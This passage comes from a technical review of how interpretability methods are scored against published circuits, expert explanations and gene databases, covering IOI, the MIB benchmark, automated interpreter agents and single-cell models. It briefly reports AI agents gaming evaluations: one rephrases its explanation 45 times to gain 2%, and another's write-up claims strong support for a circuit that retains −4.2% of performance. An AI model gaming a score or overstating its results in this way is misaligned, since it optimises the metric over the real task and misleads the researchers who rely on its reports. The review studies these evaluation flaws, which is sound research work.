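They then searched for what the published circuit was missing. The search could add any of the 144 heads at any of 25 kinds of position in the prompt, such as the first mention of the subject. It chose 63 additions. On the test set of 26,000 prompts, the extended circuit reproduced 169 of the 225 errors, up from 32, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Random additions and a simple bias in the output did worse. The bias was an important control because, in a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues found that shifting the scores towards the repeated name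 could reproduce errors as well as some of their other remedies did.

This is good evidence that components outside the published circuit affect the model's answers, although some of the 63 additions may be heads that were already in the circuit, restored at another position. The published circuit may still be a reasonable account of how the model gets the answer right, which is what Kevin Wang and colleagues set out to explain. But a discovery method that found the missing components would lose precision when scored against that circuit.

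*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 paper by Niels uit de Bos and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, which showed that the circuit can fail systematically on ordinary inputs. Jatin Nainani and colleagues reached a more favourable result, also in 2024. They tested GPT-2 Small on prompts that repeated the recipient's name as well, so picking the name that isn't repeated should no longer work. The model still did the task, and it reused all of the circuit's heads with some extra connections.

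### A head's label depends on the task

Researchers who publish a circuit also label what each head does, based on the task they were studying. Head 10.10 of GPT-2 Small (layer 10, head 10) is a backup name mover in the IOI circuit. Zheng and colleagues report that earlier researchers found it could act in the acronym circuit either as a letter mover, which copies a letter to the output, or as a bridge, which passes letter information to other heads. Head 8.11 could also do both, depending on the intervention.

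S³martCirc classified head 10.10 as one that transforms information and head 8.11 as one that passes it on. Zheng and colleagues argue that neither classification is a mistake, because their method identifies a head's dominant role over many examples, while the earlier researchers tested what each head could do under specific interventions. They may be right, but then the published labels are a poor test for these two heads, because either classification would match one of the head's known roles.

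In another case, Anthropic's HeadVis study (2026) found that an attention head known for one behaviour had three. An evaluator using the original label would have marked the other two as errors. The label correctly described what the head did on the task where it had been studied.

### How ablation changes faithfulness

Researchers can avoid these gaps by dropping the list and testing only a circuit's faithfulness, meaning whether it reproduces the model's behaviour. But in 2024 Joseph Miller and colleagues showed that faithfulness depends heavily on how researchers ablate the rest of the model, and that a different choice of ablation can reverse the ranking of discovery methods.

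Zhang and colleagues report different faithfulness scores for the same 26 heads of the published IOI circuit, depending on what replaces the activity of everything else. The score is 0.96 with average activity, 0.64 with activity from individual prompts that contain three different names, and 0.91 with optimal ablation, which uses constants trained to disturb the model's output as little as possible.

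Several of CircuitKIT's rankings reverse when the ablation method changes. EAP-GP ties for first place when the rest of the model is patched but comes fifth of six when it is set to zero, while CD-T goes from fourth to first. Seth and colleagues also ran EAP-IG on IOI in six language models. The Gemma-2-2B circuit had a faithfulness of 1.00 under patching but only 0.24 under zero ablation, while the Phi-2 circuit scored 0.98 and 1.00.

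Changing the intervention sometimes reverses the behaviour. In another CircuitKIT experiment, a circuit for refusing harmful requests recovered 85% of the model's tendency to refuse when the rest of the network received patched activity. When the rest was set to zero, the circuit's refusal score on harmful requests fell below the full model's score on harmless ones. A researcher who ran only one of these tests would draw the wrong conclusion about the other.

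None of this makes one kind of ablation correct, so researchers should report which one they used beside every faithfulness score.

### When overlap and faithfulness disagree

A circuit can contain most of the listed components and still fail to do the task. For example, the small circuit for continuing repeated text needs both a previous-token head and an induction head. A method that finds only the induction head has a recall of 50%, but its circuit can't do the task at all.

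Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, made this case when they introduced EAP-IG. The original method, EAP, scores a connection using the gradient at one point:

EAP score = (z′ − z) · gradient of the loss at the original input

Here z is the activity that the connection carries on the original input, and z′ is its activity on an altered input. If the loss is flat at the original input, the score is close to zero, even when a full change from z to z′ would have a large effect. EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs, usually five, so it is less likely to miss such a connection.

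Earlier work had used EAP's high overlap with hand-made circuits as evidence that it worked. Hanna and colleagues compared EAP with EAP-IG on six tasks in GPT-2 Small. Both methods produced circuits whose nodes overlapped heavily with reference circuits found through causal interventions, but EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on all six tasks and clearly more faithful on several. The researchers concluded that measuring overlap can't replace measuring faithfulness.

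CD-T's circuit is faithful, and none of its top 15 components are canonical heads. Seth and colleagues describe it as an equally faithful, non-canonical circuit, but their faithfulness scores apply to much more than 15 components. In their other experiments with the same setting, the circuit kept about 70% of the model. A circuit of that size could easily include canonical heads that CD-T ranked lower. The result shows that CD-T ranks components differently from the IOI researchers, but not that GPT-2 Small has a second mechanism for the task.

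### Several circuits for the same task

Makou and colleagues provide better evidence that one task can have several valid circuits. They studied a simple copying task in which a model sees A B C D, then later A B C, and should continue with D. They ran ACDC on five Pythia language models, using tokens that were rare, common or in between, and repeated each run three times, which gave 75 circuits.

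The circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, as if the model used different mechanisms for them. But connections found only with one group of tokens also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated runs on the same group also gave different circuits that did the same thing.

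Makou and colleagues found no reliable sign of separate mechanisms in the Pythia models, but this might have been because their tests couldn't detect them. To check, they trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed by ablation that different components carried out each rule. The same tests detected the difference in these transformers. In the Pythia models, they didn't look for differences between token positions or between features inside a component.

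If a researcher had published one of these 75 circuits as the answer for its model, a second run of ACDC on the same task would lose points for every connection that differed, even though its circuit worked equally well. Maxime Méloux and colleagues found the same problem in 2025 when they listed all possible explanations of some toy models and several different circuits met the usual criteria.

Makou and colleagues also found that a circuit's measured accuracy depends on whether the test keeps whole components or only the selected connections. Many evaluations keep every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one connection in the circuit. This raised the apparent accuracy of circuits by up to 85 percentage points. Listing a circuit's heads is therefore a much weaker claim than listing its connections, and a circuit may pass a test on its heads mainly because of connections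 that the method never selected.

### Scoring circuits without a list

MIB, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, avoids published circuits altogether for its four natural language models. It calculates faithfulness at ten circuit sizes and turns the resulting curve into two measures:

CPR = area under the faithfulness curve

CMD = area between the faithfulness curve and 1

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how well circuits do the task, so higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far their behavior is from the full model's, so 0 is best. If method A's circuits have a faithfulness of 1.2 at every size and method B's have 0.9, A has the better CPR (1.2 against 0.9) but B has the better CMD (0.1 against 0.2). A circuit's faithfulness can exceed 1 if it leaves out components that hurt performance, such as the negative name movers in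 IOI.

CMD depends mostly on large circuits because it gives equal weight to all sizes from 0% to 100% of the connections. A method whose circuits did nothing up to 1% and were perfect from 2% onwards would have a CMD of only about 0.015. Random circuits get about 0.75, the same as circuits that do nothing until they contain half of the model and improve steadily from there. Hanna and colleagues were looking for circuits with 1% to 2% of the connections, and differences at that size barely affect CMD.

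To compare methods that select heads with methods that select connections, MIB counts a node as all of its outgoing connections, and a single neuron as the corresponding fraction of them. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 connections. A head in its first layer has 409 outgoing ones, more than 1% of the total, if the query, key and value inputs of later heads count separately. A head in the last layer has only two. Node-level methods did badly on MIB, and Mueller and colleagues think this is probably because each node counts as so many connections. The rule is reasonable for measuring how compact a circuit is, but it gives a node-level method little chance of including an early head in a small circuit, however important the head is.

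On the natural models, a version of EAP-IG that averages gradients between two inputs had the best average scores on both measures. Circuits found with patched activity did better than those found with average activity. Mueller and colleagues expected this, because the benchmark also patches activity to measure faithfulness.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* describes what happened when other researchers competed on the same benchmark. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits:

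- One team averaged the scores of several methods. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, its best combination reached a CPR of 2.43, compared with 2.30 for exact patching and 1.85 for the best earlier EAP-IG variant.
- Another team recalculated the scores on resampled training data and dropped connections whose effect changed sign. It matched or slightly beat the best earlier CMD on several tasks, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 its CMD was 0.45, against 0.09 for plain EAP.
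- The third team scored whole paths from input to output. It reached a CMD of 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 Small and 0.57 in Qwen-2.5, where the best methods had 0.01.

A good result on one model doesn't guarantee a good result on another. The new methods also have no published AUROC on MIB's constructed model, so the competition can't show whether they find the right components or just build circuits that perform well.

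### How the rankings compare

Mueller and colleagues report AUROC on their constructed model, which also performs IOI, beside CMD on natural models. Here are some of their results on IOI, with CircuitKIT's count of canonical heads added where it tested the same kind of method:

| Method | Canonical heads found | AUROC, constructed model | CMD, GPT-2 Small | CMD, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | not tested | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
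| EAP | 9 of 15 | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP with average activity | not tested | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, between inputs | 9 of 15 | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| EAP-IG, between activations | not tested | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Uniform gradient sampling | not tested | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes | not tested | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Random | not tested | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Uniform gradient sampling learns which connections the model does not need. The information flow routes method keeps a connection if the vectors at its two ends are similar, and it makes no interventions.

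Across the ten method variants that have all three MIB scores, the rank correlation between results on the constructed model and on GPT-2 Small is about zero. The correlation between the constructed model and Qwen-2.5 is 0.65, higher than the 0.47 between the two natural models, so the difference between artificial and real networks does not fully explain the disagreement. Much of it comes from exact patching, which is the best method on GPT-2 Small and one of the worst on the other two models. Without exact patching, the correlation between the constructed model and GPT-2 Small rises to about 0.35. Ten variants, several of them closely related, are too few to conclude much more.

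Testing against published circuits gives a third ranking of the methods. ACDC was among the best methods when Gupta and colleagues tested it on 16 InterpBench models, but in CircuitKIT it found only 2 of the 15 canonical heads. The InterpBench test scored connections, which ACDC selects, while CircuitKIT scored nodes, so ACDC's connections had to be converted to nodes. That conversion probably explains more of the difference than whether the circuit was constructed or published, but nobody has run both tests with the same scoring rule.

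The comparison between EAP and EAP-IG is more informative, because several groups have made it. Both recover nine canonical heads. On the 16 InterpBench models, EAP-IG was clearly better, and Hanna and colleagues found its circuits more faithful. In this case, comparison with the published list missed an improvement that two other kinds of test detected. However, EAP scored slightly higher than one of the EAP-IG variants on MIB's constructed model, and in CircuitKIT it was more faithful under zero ablation.

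Information flow routes also performs very differently depending on the test. On the constructed model, its AUROC of 0.71 equals that of the EAP-IG variant that did best on average on the natural models. But on IOI in Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1, its CMD was worse than that of random circuits. It may rank relevant connections fairly high but omit a few essential ones, which would hurt CMD far more than AUROC.

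EAP with average activity beats ordinary EAP on the constructed model, 0.78 to 0.73, but its CMD on GPT-2 Small is about ten times as large. The way MIB calculates CMD may explain this reversal. MIB ablates circuits by patching in activity from another prompt, and ordinary EAP estimates the effect of exactly that kind of patching. Measuring CMD again with average activity would show how much of ordinary EAP's lead on GPT-2 Small comes from this match.

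## Expert explanations as the ground truth for automated interpreters

Researchers who publish a circuit usually list its components and explain what each one does. These explanations can serve as the answer key for testing an automated interpreter, a system in which a language model studies a component and describes its role. In March 2026, Haklay and colleagues tested such a system on six published circuits and then looked for faults in the test itself.

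### The agent and the one-shot baseline

The six circuits come from four language models. In the coloured-objects task, the model reads a list of objects with their colours and must give the colour of one. In entity tracking, it reads which object is in which box and must name the contents of one box.

| Task | Model | Components | Published groups | Largest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification (IOI) | GPT-2 Small | 18 | 6 | 4 (22%) |
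| IOI | Pythia-160M | 14 | 7 | 4 (29%) |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 Small | 12 | 2 | 8 (67%) |
| Acronyms | GPT-2 Small | 8 | 3 | 4 (50%) |
| Coloured objects | GPT-2 XL | 27 | 3 | 11 (41%) |
| Entity tracking | Llama-7B | 61 | 4 | 40 (66%) |

The agent receives one component of the circuit at a time, such as layer 9, head 9, with example prompts and some initial measurements, so it doesn't have to find the circuit itself. It runs on Claude Opus 4.1, a language model from Anthropic, and has three main tools. One shows where a head attends, another patches a component's activity, and the third, the logit lens, translates a component's output directly into predictions of the next token. In each round, the agent proposes two to five hypotheses and designs experiments to decide between them, often using prompts it writes itself. At the end, it describes the component in one to three sentences. In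 a separate step, a language model groups components with similar functions and describes each group.

The one-shot baseline uses the same language model, but it can't revise its hypothesis or explore alternatives.

In one run on head 9.9 of GPT-2 Small, the agent saw that the head attended mostly to the person who wasn't giving anything. It then tested other verbs, swapped the order of the names and added a third person. It concluded that the head promotes the name of the likely recipient, but only when the recipient is human. The main part of this answer matches the published label, "name mover". The published explanation doesn't mention a restriction to humans, so it can't be used to tell whether the agent discovered a real restriction or made a mistake.

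### Scoring the descriptions

The output can match the published analysis in its description of each component, its assignment of components to groups, and its description of each group. Haklay and colleagues use the term "component functionality accuracy" for accuracy on the first and "component assignment accuracy" for the second. They used another language model, GPT-5, as the judge.

The system invents its own groups, so an evaluator has to pair each one with a published group before scoring the assignments. The Hungarian algorithm, for example, finds the pairing with the most components in common. Suppose the published groups are {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5}, and the system returns {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5}. The best pairing leaves only component 3 in the wrong group, so accuracy is 80%.

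Unequal group sizes inflate some of these scores. A system that put every component into a single group would correctly classify 67% of the components in Greater-Than and 66% in entity tracking, but only 22% in IOI. The entity-tracking key also lists head 11.23 in three groups and head 12.23 in two, so a system that puts each head in only one group can't fully reproduce it.

By these measures, the agent appeared competitive with the human experts. But Haklay and colleagues scored only final answers, so their scores did not directly reflect the agent's ability to test and refine hypotheses, which they regard as its main advantage over the baseline.

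*The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes an evaluator that examines the research process by running the code behind a piece of interpretability research and checking whether the conclusions follow from the results. Its test tasks include ten agent-run replications of known circuits. In one IOI replication, the write-up claimed strong support for its hypothesis although the circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance. Comparing the write-up with the published explanation could have missed this mismatch if the write-up had described the right mechanism.

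### Labels that fit a group better than its members

Some of the published labels are doubtful. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) labels head 2.6 as the only previous-token head in Pythia-160M's IOI circuit. Haklay and colleagues ran the model on 150 ordinary texts and found that this head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. The previous token could still be the head's most common target, and the label could be correct for IOI prompts, since a head's role can depend on the task.

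The entity-tracking circuit has a larger problem of the same kind. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) assigned roles to groups of heads, and the largest group, with 40 heads, consists of "value fetchers". These heads should attend to the correct object and copy it to the output. Haklay and colleagues tested each of the 40 on 500 examples:

- Only 12 heads attended most strongly to the correct object in more than half of the examples. Head 15.5 did so in 90% of them and head 14.13 in 2%.
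- When the researchers applied the logit lens to head 24.5, the top prediction was a wrong object from the prompt in 66% of the examples.
- Patching a head's activity from another prompt rarely raised the probability of the correct object by 1% or more. No head exceeded 18% of the examples. This fits the label, but a head with no effect would pass the test too.

A group of heads can fetch the right value even if many of them do so unreliably. The original claim about the group may therefore be true, and the mistake may be using it as the correct answer for each head.

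### The heads missing from the IOI key

Haklay and colleagues scored 18 heads for IOI in GPT-2 Small, whereas *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) listed 26. The 18 include none of the eight backup name movers but every head in the other six classes.

Omitting the backup name movers removes the largest class and probably the hardest one for the agent, since they do little until researchers ablate the regular name movers.

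However, the missing labels were among the least precise. Wang and colleagues chose the eight heads with the largest direct effect after the ablation and reported that only four closely resembled name movers. Two others attended equally to both names, one favoured the first mention of the subject, and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses. Leaving these heads out makes the ground truth more precise, but the IOI scores then apply to 69% of the published circuit.

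Some of the remaining labels also have weaker support than others. Wang and colleagues wrote that they lacked the time to fully validate the roles of the duplicate-token and induction heads. The circuit lists four induction heads, but they reported both characteristic behaviours on random repeated text for only two. They also left open how the induction heads produce the position signal that the circuit uses. An automated interpreter could therefore be right when it disagrees with one of these labels.

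### Recalling the answers from memory

A language model's training data may also have included the expert explanation. Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 to list the heads in the IOI circuit and their roles, without access to the web or any experiments. The published part of its reply places 16 of the 18 scored heads in the correct class, including all four S-inhibition heads and all four induction heads, but wrongly adds two heads to the duplicate-token class. GPT-5, the judge, recalled the circuit less accurately. For example, it correctly identified two of the three name movers but described duplicate-token heads 0.1 and 0.10 as previous-token heads.

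This knowledge was hard to notice in the experiments. Claude's outputs never mentioned recognising the task, and most of its explanations didn't use the original terminology, although the one-shot system once called head 9.9 a "name mover". Neither system reproduced the published explanations perfectly, even though the model behind both could describe most of the circuit from memory.

Claude could give a plausible answer without remembering a paper. When the researchers asked about the entity-tracking circuit, Claude said in every run that it didn't recognise the circuit. It still proposed that some heads link objects to boxes, others process the question, and later heads retrieve the object and copy it to the output, which is broadly what the original researchers had found. The task has a limited number of sensible solutions, so a good guess can earn points without any experiment.

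Both problems are worse because few circuits have been studied well, and those circuits overlap. The three GPT-2 Small tasks together cover only 27 of the model's 144 heads. Four of the eight heads in the acronym circuit (2.2, 4.11, 5.8 and 9.9) are also in the IOI key. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 pass on information from earlier tokens or words in both circuits, and head 9.9 copies the answer in both. An interpreter that had memorized only the IOI paper would therefore have useful hints for three of the eight acronym heads.

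### The noise experiment

To find out whether the systems relied on their experiments or on memory, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the experimental results on the IOI task. For each result, they shuffled the values at random and mixed the shuffled version with the original:

noisy result = (1 − α) × original result + α × shuffled result

The systems receive the true results at α = 0 and only shuffled ones at α = 1. A system that relied entirely on memory should score equally well at every value of α, particularly since its instructions give the head's layer and number.

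Both systems got much worse once α exceeded 0.7, which rules out memory as the whole explanation. Below that level, their accuracy hardly changed, perhaps because they were using memory or because they could still detect the true result despite the noise.

The second possibility is quite plausible. Suppose the logit lens gives "Mary" a probability of 0.8, and shuffling moves that 0.8 to an unrelated word among the tens of thousands in the vocabulary. At α = 0.5, "Mary" and the unrelated word each get about 0.4, and an interpreter can easily identify which one belongs to the prompt. At α = 0.9, "Mary" gets 0.08 and the unrelated word gets 0.72.

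The drop at high noise doesn't show that memory was unimportant at low noise. The agent's instructions require it to base its conclusions only on experimental results, so it might follow results that contradict its memory but still use memory to interpret results that match what it remembers. The experiment covers only IOI and doesn't estimate how many points of the systems' scores came from memory.

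A more direct control would be to score the language model's descriptions of every component before it sees any results, then report how much the experiments improve that score. Testing on other versions of a model would also help. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* followed circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters through training. Individual heads in the IOI circuit changed, but the overall algorithm stayed much the same. Memorised head numbers would be useless on an unpublished version, though an interpreter could still guess the algorithm. Khan and colleagues avoided much of the problem by taking their answers from programs and leaving out IOI.

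### How memory increases inspection bias

A language model is most likely to have memorized explanations of the components that researchers have studied most, because more papers, tutorials and discussions describe them. An automated interpreter therefore does best on the components most likely to be included in the ground truth.

In the earlier example of a model with 100 relevant components, the curated list contains 32 of the 40 well-studied components and 6 of the 60 little-studied ones. Suppose an interpreter can work out the role of half the components in each group from experiments. When experiments fail, it can recall the published role for 80% of the listed well-studied components and 10% of the listed little-studied ones.

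| | Listed, well studied | Listed, little studied | Not listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components | 32 | 6 | 62 |
| Correct from experiments | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Correct with memory | 90% | 55% | 50% |
| Number correct | 28.8 | 3.3 | 31 |

The interpreter gets 32.1 of the 38 listed components right, or 84%. Its accuracy over the whole model is 63%, and it would be 50% on a new model that nobody has written about.

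Inverse weighting can't correct this. With the same weights as before, the estimate is 69%, which is still too high because an interpreter can reproduce a memorized role only for components whose roles have been published.

### Swapping the weights of two heads

Haklay and colleagues propose a measure that doesn't need expert explanations. If two heads have the same function, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's output. They make two exchanges for each pair of heads. One exchanges the query and key weights (KQ), which determine where a head attends, and the other exchanges the value and output weights (OV), which determine what information it passes on. The distance between heads h₁ and h₂ is

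distance(h₁, h₂) = ½ × (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV)

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before and after the exchange. It is zero if the probabilities don't change. The researchers measured every pair of heads within each task on 40 examples.

They then used the silhouette score to see how well a grouping fits these distances. For each head,

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

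where a is its average distance to the other heads in its group and b is its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. If a is 0.20 and b is 0.25, the silhouette is 0.2. The score for a grouping is the average over all heads. It ranges from −1 to 1, and higher is better.

| Task | Random groups | Expert groups | Agent, average | Agent, best run | One-shot, average | One-shot, best run |
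|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.21 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.09 | −0.08 |

Greater-Than has no score. Its published analysis contains only one group of heads, and a silhouette needs at least two groups.

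Expert groupings scored higher than random ones on all five tasks, so the published groups correspond to something measurable in the models. The agent and the baseline usually scored between the two, and their scores varied a lot from run to run. A researcher could use the measure to choose the most coherent of several runs without knowing the published answer.

Haklay and colleagues also checked whether groupings with higher silhouette scores agreed more closely with the experts'. The Kendall correlation was 0.74 for IOI in GPT-2 Small and between 0.32 and 0.51 for acronyms, coloured objects and entity tracking. For IOI in Pythia-160M it was only 0.03 (p = 0.81). Either the silhouette score fails on this circuit or the published grouping is poor. The second explanation has some support because this circuit has the doubtful previous-token head and the agent's best grouping scored higher than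 the experts'. But the results can't settle which explanation is right, because the silhouette score is itself being tested.

The measure could also mislead in other ways. Heads in the same group are often in neighbouring layers, such as the S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 and the name movers in layers 9 and 10. These heads receive similar inputs, so their weights may be easier to exchange whatever their function. Comparing them with groups of heads from neighbouring layers, rather than with random groups, would control for this. Two heads that do very little would also appear interchangeable, which could be a problem for the omitted backup name movers. The measure also tests only the grouping, so a system could group the heads perfectly and still describe every group wrongly. Haklay and colleagues present it as a proof of concept that solves only some of the problems they found.

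### Agreement among automatic explainers

SAE features rarely have expert explanations because there are too many features for experts to explain. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead used agreement among three language models. Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each explained 16,384 features of the language model Gemma-2-9B. The software splits the explanations into phrases, clusters similar phrases and calculates a consensus score from 0 to 1. If each model contributes one phrase, the score is 1 when all three agree, 1/3 when two agree and 0 when none do.

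Kim and colleagues acknowledge that agreement could reflect a bias the three models share, so they also show the user three automatic scores for each explanation. Three experts used the software to sort features into five categories, such as those with a good explanation and those with no coherent pattern. The experts labelled some features by hand, and a classifier extended their labels to the rest.

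One of the experts usually read the consensus before looking at the texts that activate a feature. For feature 10361 the consensus was "missing". The expert searched the texts for that idea, found few matches and decided that the explanation needed revision. The expert then looked more closely, found paraphrases such as "citation omitted" and changed the label to well explained. The same thing happened with two more features. Kim and colleagues call this anchoring, which means that the first information a person sees influences their judgement too much. The other two experts looked at the texts first and showed no such pattern. Three labels from one person are weak evidence, but it is easy to hide the consensus until the expert has formed an opinion.

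Consensus also can't reveal some faults in the features themselves. One feature responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station", but not to "state", which had its own feature. The explanation of each feature could be accurate, and an expert noticed the arbitrary split only by comparing the two.

To measure the experts' accuracy, Kim and colleagues built a reference set of 233 features. One of the researchers decided the final labels after reading a language model's reasons for its own labels. The researcher was therefore exposed to the same kind of influence, and the paper says that the set reflects that person's interpretation and isn't independent ground truth. Accuracy here is macro-F1, which combines precision and recall and gives all five categories equal weight:

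| Labels | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Automatic scores alone | 0.36 |
| One expert, with the classifier | 0.37 to 0.41 |
| One expert, hand labels only | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| Three experts combined | 0.62 |

Most of the apparent benefit of combining the experts came from replacing the classifier's labels with hand labels. This added a net 158 correct labels across the three sessions, while majority voting added 9. The combined score is no better than the experts' individual scores on the features they had labelled by hand, although those were different sets of features.

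### When automatic scores and experts disagree

Another substitute for expert explanations is to test how well a language model can use an explanation to predict when the feature is active. Parkhamchuk and Payne, in *automating interpretability with agents 2*, used scores of this kind to compare three sources of explanations on 27 SAE features. Explanations from a one-shot system called Delphi averaged 83.8%, those from an agent with tools for testing hypotheses averaged 81.6%, and those from human experts averaged 67.6%.

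Parkhamchuk and Payne still considered the human explanations better, because these covered weak activations and effects on the model's output. For one feature, Delphi's explanation was "The phrase 'so far'", which scored 97.5% on predicting which texts activate the feature. The human explanation added "thus far" and "to date" and scored 59%. The researchers think the scoring model had trouble applying detailed explanations. There is no independent answer key to show which explanations are better, and their preference for the human explanations rests on criteria they wrote themselves.

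The agent's behaviour is another reason for caution. On one feature, it stopped investigating and rephrased its explanation 45 times to gain 2%. A simple script that tried several styles of explanation and kept the highest-scoring one beat both the agent and Delphi. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues tested four such scores on two language models and found that the scores depend heavily on the evaluation setup, so they don't reliably measure stable properties of the features.

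## Gene databases as the ground truth for single-cell models

A single-cell foundation model is a transformer trained on the gene activity of millions of individual cells. Geneformer and scGPT, for example, process a cell much as a language model processes text, with genes in place of words.

Biologists want to use single-cell models to find which genes regulate which. A transcription factor is a protein that raises or lowers the activity of certain genes, called its targets. If a model has learned these links, they might show up as high attention between a factor and its targets. Researchers usually test this by comparing the attention scores of gene pairs with a curated database.

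Unlike a published circuit, a gene database describes cells rather than the model, so a method that correctly reports that the model doesn't use regulatory links would get a low score.

### How curators compiled TRRUST

TRRUST is a list of transcription factors and their targets that curators compiled from abstracts. Han, Shim and colleagues (2015) explain in *TRRUST* that software searched 7.7 million abstracts on human biology and extracted 57,360 sentences that named a transcription factor and another gene. Curators read 17,409 of these, starting with sentences that contained words such as "regulate" and "promoter". They then ranked the rest by how closely the wording resembled sentences they had already accepted, and read the top 6,000, leaving about 34,000 unread.

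The result was a list of 8,015 pairs. As with protein interactions, a pair could be listed only if a researcher had been interested enough to test it. Both names also had to appear in one sentence of an abstract, and familiar wording made the pair more likely to be included.

Han and colleagues began with 1,984 candidate factors, but only 748 have a listed target and 275 have five or more. The other 473 factors with targets have at most four each, or at most 1,892 pairs in total. The 275 factors are therefore 14% of the candidates but account for at least 76% of the list. Some factors really do have more targets than others, so this skew doesn't prove bias. But about 72% of the pairs were missing from three other curated databases, which suggests that each database covers only part of the literature.

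According to *Mechanisms of cellular senescence combined with molecular docking strategies*, the second version is only slightly larger, with 8,444 human pairs for 800 factors. *Discovery of Novel Pain Regulators Through Integration of Cross‐Species High‐Throughput Data* calls TRRUST highly reliable but "likely to suffer from low coverage", and supplements it with data from large-scale experiments.

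### Attention scores compared with TRRUST

The most detailed test of attention scores against TRRUST is a preprint from February 2026. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, reports 37 analyses of Geneformer and scGPT. Attention scores often recovered TRRUST pairs better than chance, but the results varied widely:

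| Model | Cells | AUROC on TRRUST pairs |
|---|---|---|
| scGPT | Kidney | 0.86 to 0.93 |
| Geneformer, small version | Brain | 0.44 to 0.55 |
| Geneformer, large version, all layers | Brain | 0.54 |
| Geneformer, large version, best layer | Brain | 0.69 |
| Geneformer, large version, best layer | K562 (a leukaemia cell line) | 0.75 |

Two algorithms designed to infer gene regulation, GENIE3 and GRNBoost2, scored only 0.52 and 0.53 on brain tissue. TRRUST combines findings from many tissues, and brain cells may not use many of the listed links. The low scores may therefore be due more to the list's poor match with brain tissue than to weaknesses in the methods.

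The kidney data contained only 51 listed pairs among about 3.7 million possible ones. Kendiukhov kept the 100 highest-scoring targets for each of 1,930 genes, or 193,000 pairs. Even if these had included all 51 listed pairs, precision would have been 0.03% and F1 about 0.0005. With so few listed pairs, F1 depends on a few hits. When the number of cells rose from 200 to 1,000, F1 fell and AUROC rose in all nine runs.

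Kendiukhov suggested that mixing different kinds of cells dilutes the attention scores, and proposed scoring each group of similar cells separately. This multiplied F1 by up to 1.85 in simulated data, but the best layer's AUROC stayed at 0.69 on Geneformer's real attention scores.

### A null model that preserves the shape of the list

A method can earn part of a good score on TRRUST by favoring genes that appear often on the list. Suppose factor A has 18 listed targets among 100 genes, and factor B has 2 among the same 100. A method gives every pair with A the same high score and every pair with B the same low score. These scores don't distinguish a factor's listed targets from the other genes, but the AUROC is 0.72 because 18 of the 20 listed pairs involve A.

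A degree-preserving null model measures this effect by shuffling the list while keeping the number of targets for each factor and the number of factors for each target. One way to do this is to take two factors, set aside the targets they share, and randomly redistribute the rest between them so that each factor has as many targets as before. After many such exchanges, most of the pairs are wrong.

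Kendiukhov's best-known comparison of this kind used correlation scores, which measure how closely the activity of two genes rises and falls together across cells. It covered 38 factors and about 76,000 possible pairs, of which TRRUST lists 61. All 61 pairs involve only 18 of the factors, and 37 involve GATA1, PPARG or EGR1. The correlation scores had an AUROC of 0.76 on the real list and 0.69 on the shuffled ones. Of the 0.26 above chance (0.5), 0.19 came from the shape of the list and only 0.07 from the specific pairs.

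In K562 cells, Geneformer's attention had an AUROC of 0.66 on the real list and 0.63 on the shuffled ones. The difference was barely significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.046). Another table in the study gives the same layer an AUROC of 0.71 on TRRUST pairs in K562 cells, so two of the study's own estimates differ by more than the real and shuffled results do.

The null model shows that a high AUROC on TRRUST is weak evidence that a model has learned specific regulatory links. The score could still partly reflect real biology, since GATA1 may regulate more genes than most factors do and a model could have learned this. But TRRUST alone isn't enough to tell whether a factor has many listed targets because it regulates many genes or because biologists have studied it a lot.

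Ranking genes separately for each factor removes the effect of factors' target counts. The correlation scores then had an average AUROC of 0.69, about 0.035 above the null model, but only 7 of the 18 factors were reliably above chance. Most of this score must therefore come from the targets. Genes that TRRUST lists as a target of any factor apparently tend to score highly with all the factors. The averages are also noisy, since 13 of the 18 factors have only one or two listed targets in these data.

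Some TRRUST entries may come from studies of correlated activity, which would make the comparison circular. Kendiukhov checked this by keeping only pairs whose entries include whether the factor raises or lowers its target's activity, since establishing that usually takes a more direct experiment. This left 33 of the 61 pairs. The overall AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.74, and the average for individual factors barely changed, so circular entries don't seem to explain the result.

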